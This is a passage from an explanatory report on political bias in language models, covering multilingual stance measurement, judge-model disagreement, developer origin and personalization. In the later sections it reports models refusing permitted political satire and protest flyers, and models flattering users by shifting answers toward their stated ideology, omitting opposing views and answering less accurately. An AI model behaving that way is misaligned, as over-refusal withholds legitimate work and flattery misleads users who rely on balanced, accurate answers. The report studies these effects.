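These tests use a fixed scale of support and opposition. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) instead measured each model against its own one-sided writing. The study tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, which the study calls a cell, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. That produced 2,464 cells and about 74,000 passages.

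Separate programs then turned every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In each cell, a linear probe learned to tell the passages for the position from those against it, and then scored the neutral ones. (This probe reads finished text, unlike the earlier ones, which read a model's activations.) If the probe gives a neutral passage a probability *p* of belonging to the case for the position, its score is:

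*score = 2p − 1*

A passage with *p* = 0.5 scores 0, halfway between the two sides, and one with *p* = 0.7 scores 0.4, closer to the case in favor. The researchers put the scores from three embedding programs on a common scale and averaged them for each passage. The average of these scores across the ten neutral passages is the cell's "neutral point". This method doesn't depend on where a questionnaire's creators put its center.

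Amayuelas and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each source:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts within a cell | 88.0% | – |
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in any combination | 1.4% | 12% |

Language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both mattered far less than differences within a cell, which accounted for 88 percent of the variation. Random sampling explains little of that share. When the researchers regenerated the neutral passages for five models at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates randomness, the within-cell share fell only from 87.3 to 86.8 percent.

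Rewording accounts for only part of the 88 percent. The ten prompts in a cell also asked for different genres and subtopics, such as a news article on immigration and the labor market or an editorial on immigration and security. Some of the variation may also be error in the probe, which was trained on only 20 passages. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" in the neutral prompts isolates the effect of wording better. After correction for sampling noise, these swaps moved the neutral point by 0.163, about twice as much as switching to another company's model (0.085) but less than changing the language (0.284).

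The effect of language depended heavily on the topic. On democracy, neutral texts in Arabic were closest to the case in favor and those in Japanese were closest to the case against it, a gap of 1.67 on the common scale. On immigration, French texts were closest to the case in favor and English texts were closest to the case against it. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction per language. The pattern was similar across models. The average of ten models' results predicted those of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

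### How far to trust the language effect

The models may also be similar because they all received the same translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each phrase in the prompts once into each language. If its Thai word for "regarding" sounded slightly critical, all 11 models might write more critical texts in Thai, and this would look like an effect of the language.

Amayuelas and colleagues reply that swapping near-synonyms moved the neutral point less than changing the language did, so translation could explain the result only if it mattered more than the choice of synonym. This is a fair argument that translation isn't the whole explanation, but translation could still be a large part of it. An automated check flagged 29 of the 225 translated words that set a prompt's stance for a possible problem with their positive or negative sense. One of the widest gaps between languages was on public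 transport, where Chinese and Portuguese texts were 1.2 apart in the same direction for every model. Wording or local circumstances seem a more likely cause of that gap than political views.

The one-sided texts can also move the neutral point. If a model hedges its case against immigration so heavily that it reads like a neutral report, the probe will place neutral reports near the case against. In all 16 languages, models hedged the case against more than the case for, by 0.18 to 0.71 points on a five-point scale. Some of the apparent movement in the neutral texts may therefore come from the one-sided texts.

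Human readers only partly agreed with the probe. Three raters judged neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. For individual passages, the probe's scores correlated with a rater's at 0.31 to 0.37, while the two sets of English ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. Agreement with the probe was better for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77. Each comparison was within a single language, so the results support the probe's ordering of topics but don't directly test the main finding, that neutral texts on the same topic have different positions in different languages.

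There is also no evidence that the models were matching the opinions of each language's speakers. The researchers compared the neutral points with the World Values Survey on 11 topics and found no significant correlation on any. With only 16 languages, the test could easily have missed a real correlation.

### Three judges, one set of answers

Amayuelas and colleagues also had judge models grade pairs of one-sided texts, using a procedure adapted from Anthropic's. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9 percent of 2,419 pairs even-handed, while GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 percent of the same pairs even-handed. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other two judges did.

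The gap between Gemini and GPT comes mainly from how they apply the rules. GPT often passed a pair in which one answer listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one. The researchers checked 12 disagreements by hand and agreed with Gemini on 11. The 11-point gap between the two judges is much larger than the three points that separated the top four models in Anthropic's published results.

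The judges did agree that every model performed worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where Gemini rated only 60 to 75 percent of pairs even-handed. Across all topics, the imbalances Gemini found favored the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against it. On climate change, for example, arguing for the position meant supporting environmental policies.

### The language of the dispute and the home of the developer

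Changing the language also affects questionnaire results, though usually only to a limited extent. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that it rarely changed the order of political personas. In all 14 languages, a model told to answer as a left-libertarian stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner of the political map than to the authoritarian right. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, results from the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's Aya Expanse scattered across the map as the language changed, while almost all the results from the 32-billion-parameter version clustered in the left-libertarian quarter. Poor answers could explain some of the differences. Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly sixty times as many unusable answers in Russian as in English.

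Language seems to matter more when the two sides of a dispute speak different languages. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including several territorial disputes. In English, all nine sided with Greece over Turkey on the Aegean islands. When asked about such disputes in each side's language, the models tended to support the side whose language was used. Changing the language shifted their positions more than giving them opposing arguments did. Many of these questions named two countries and asked which was justified, so they have the weaknesses of a forced choice.

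Alali and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pretraining. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since Greeks presumably wrote most of the Greek text about the islands. It would also fit the fact that Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with public opinion, because climate change divides people who share a language, unlike a border dispute, which divides people by language.

The developer's country affects how models answer some questions. In Alali and colleagues' study, DeepSeek, from China, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, including those on Xinjiang and Tibet, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral assessments in these descriptions differed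 between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. But US models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models for international users differed from those for domestic users, so the developer's country is only part of the explanation.

A model's home country is a poor guide to which governments it will criticize. In March 2026, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The models refused 14 percent of requests about places that permit such criticism and 34 percent of those about places that punish it.

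Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model, refused 16 percent of the first kind and 59 percent of the second, a wider gap than either DeepSeek model had. Grok 4 Fast, also American, refused none. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for free speech, so local censorship laws can't fully explain the pattern. The Board says it cannot determine the cause.

These results seem to conflict with the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, which included models from two Chinese developers and found that the choice of model had a tiny effect. One reason is that their topics did not include disputes over a particular government's conduct. Another is that their method compares a model only with itself. If a model praised a government in all three of its texts (for, against and neutral), the neutral text could still fall halfway between the other two.

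### When the model knows the user

A user's politics can influence an answer even if the question stays the same. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models short biographies of imaginary users before some questions. Every model with enough usable answers shifted toward the user's stated ideology, whether liberal or conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that Brazilian researchers found the same kind of shift in all 21 models they tested.

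A biography that names the user's ideology is probably a stronger hint than most conversations contain. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, therefore studied real accounts. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, policies and voting through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats showed how much answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two judge models, which were not told whether memory was on, rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to 3 (favors the Republican side).

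With memory on, answers moved toward the user's side by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The average would move about that much if one answer in twelve shifted by a single point and the rest stayed the same. The judges found a recommendation to vote for someone in only 2 of 576 answers to questions that asked for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, since their sources and tone hardly differed.

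CITP describes these analyses as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. A constant lean in the judges would not explain the shift, because it would affect answers with and without memory equally. But the comparison may understate personalization, since models often have access to a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. The average shift is also small, but the shifts for a few users could be larger.

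Personalization can also remove views from an answer without making it openly partisan. For *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,200 Reddit threads on politics, economics and personal conflicts. Their method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and has a judge model check how many groups a model's answers cover. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, mainly because the models left out opposing views.

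The judge agreed with human raters on 80 percent of a sample of 100 matches, and most of its errors were too generous. This makes the coverage scores uncertain, but it matters less when comparing answers with and without a stated belief. All the threads are in English, and Reddit users are not typical of the public.

A developer could defend this narrowing as deliberate, since reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's views, but could not defend a second result that way. Mundada and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. It was right 77.4 percent of the time when it knew nothing about the user and 71.2 percent when the prompt included a belief the user held, even though the votes were the same whoever asked.
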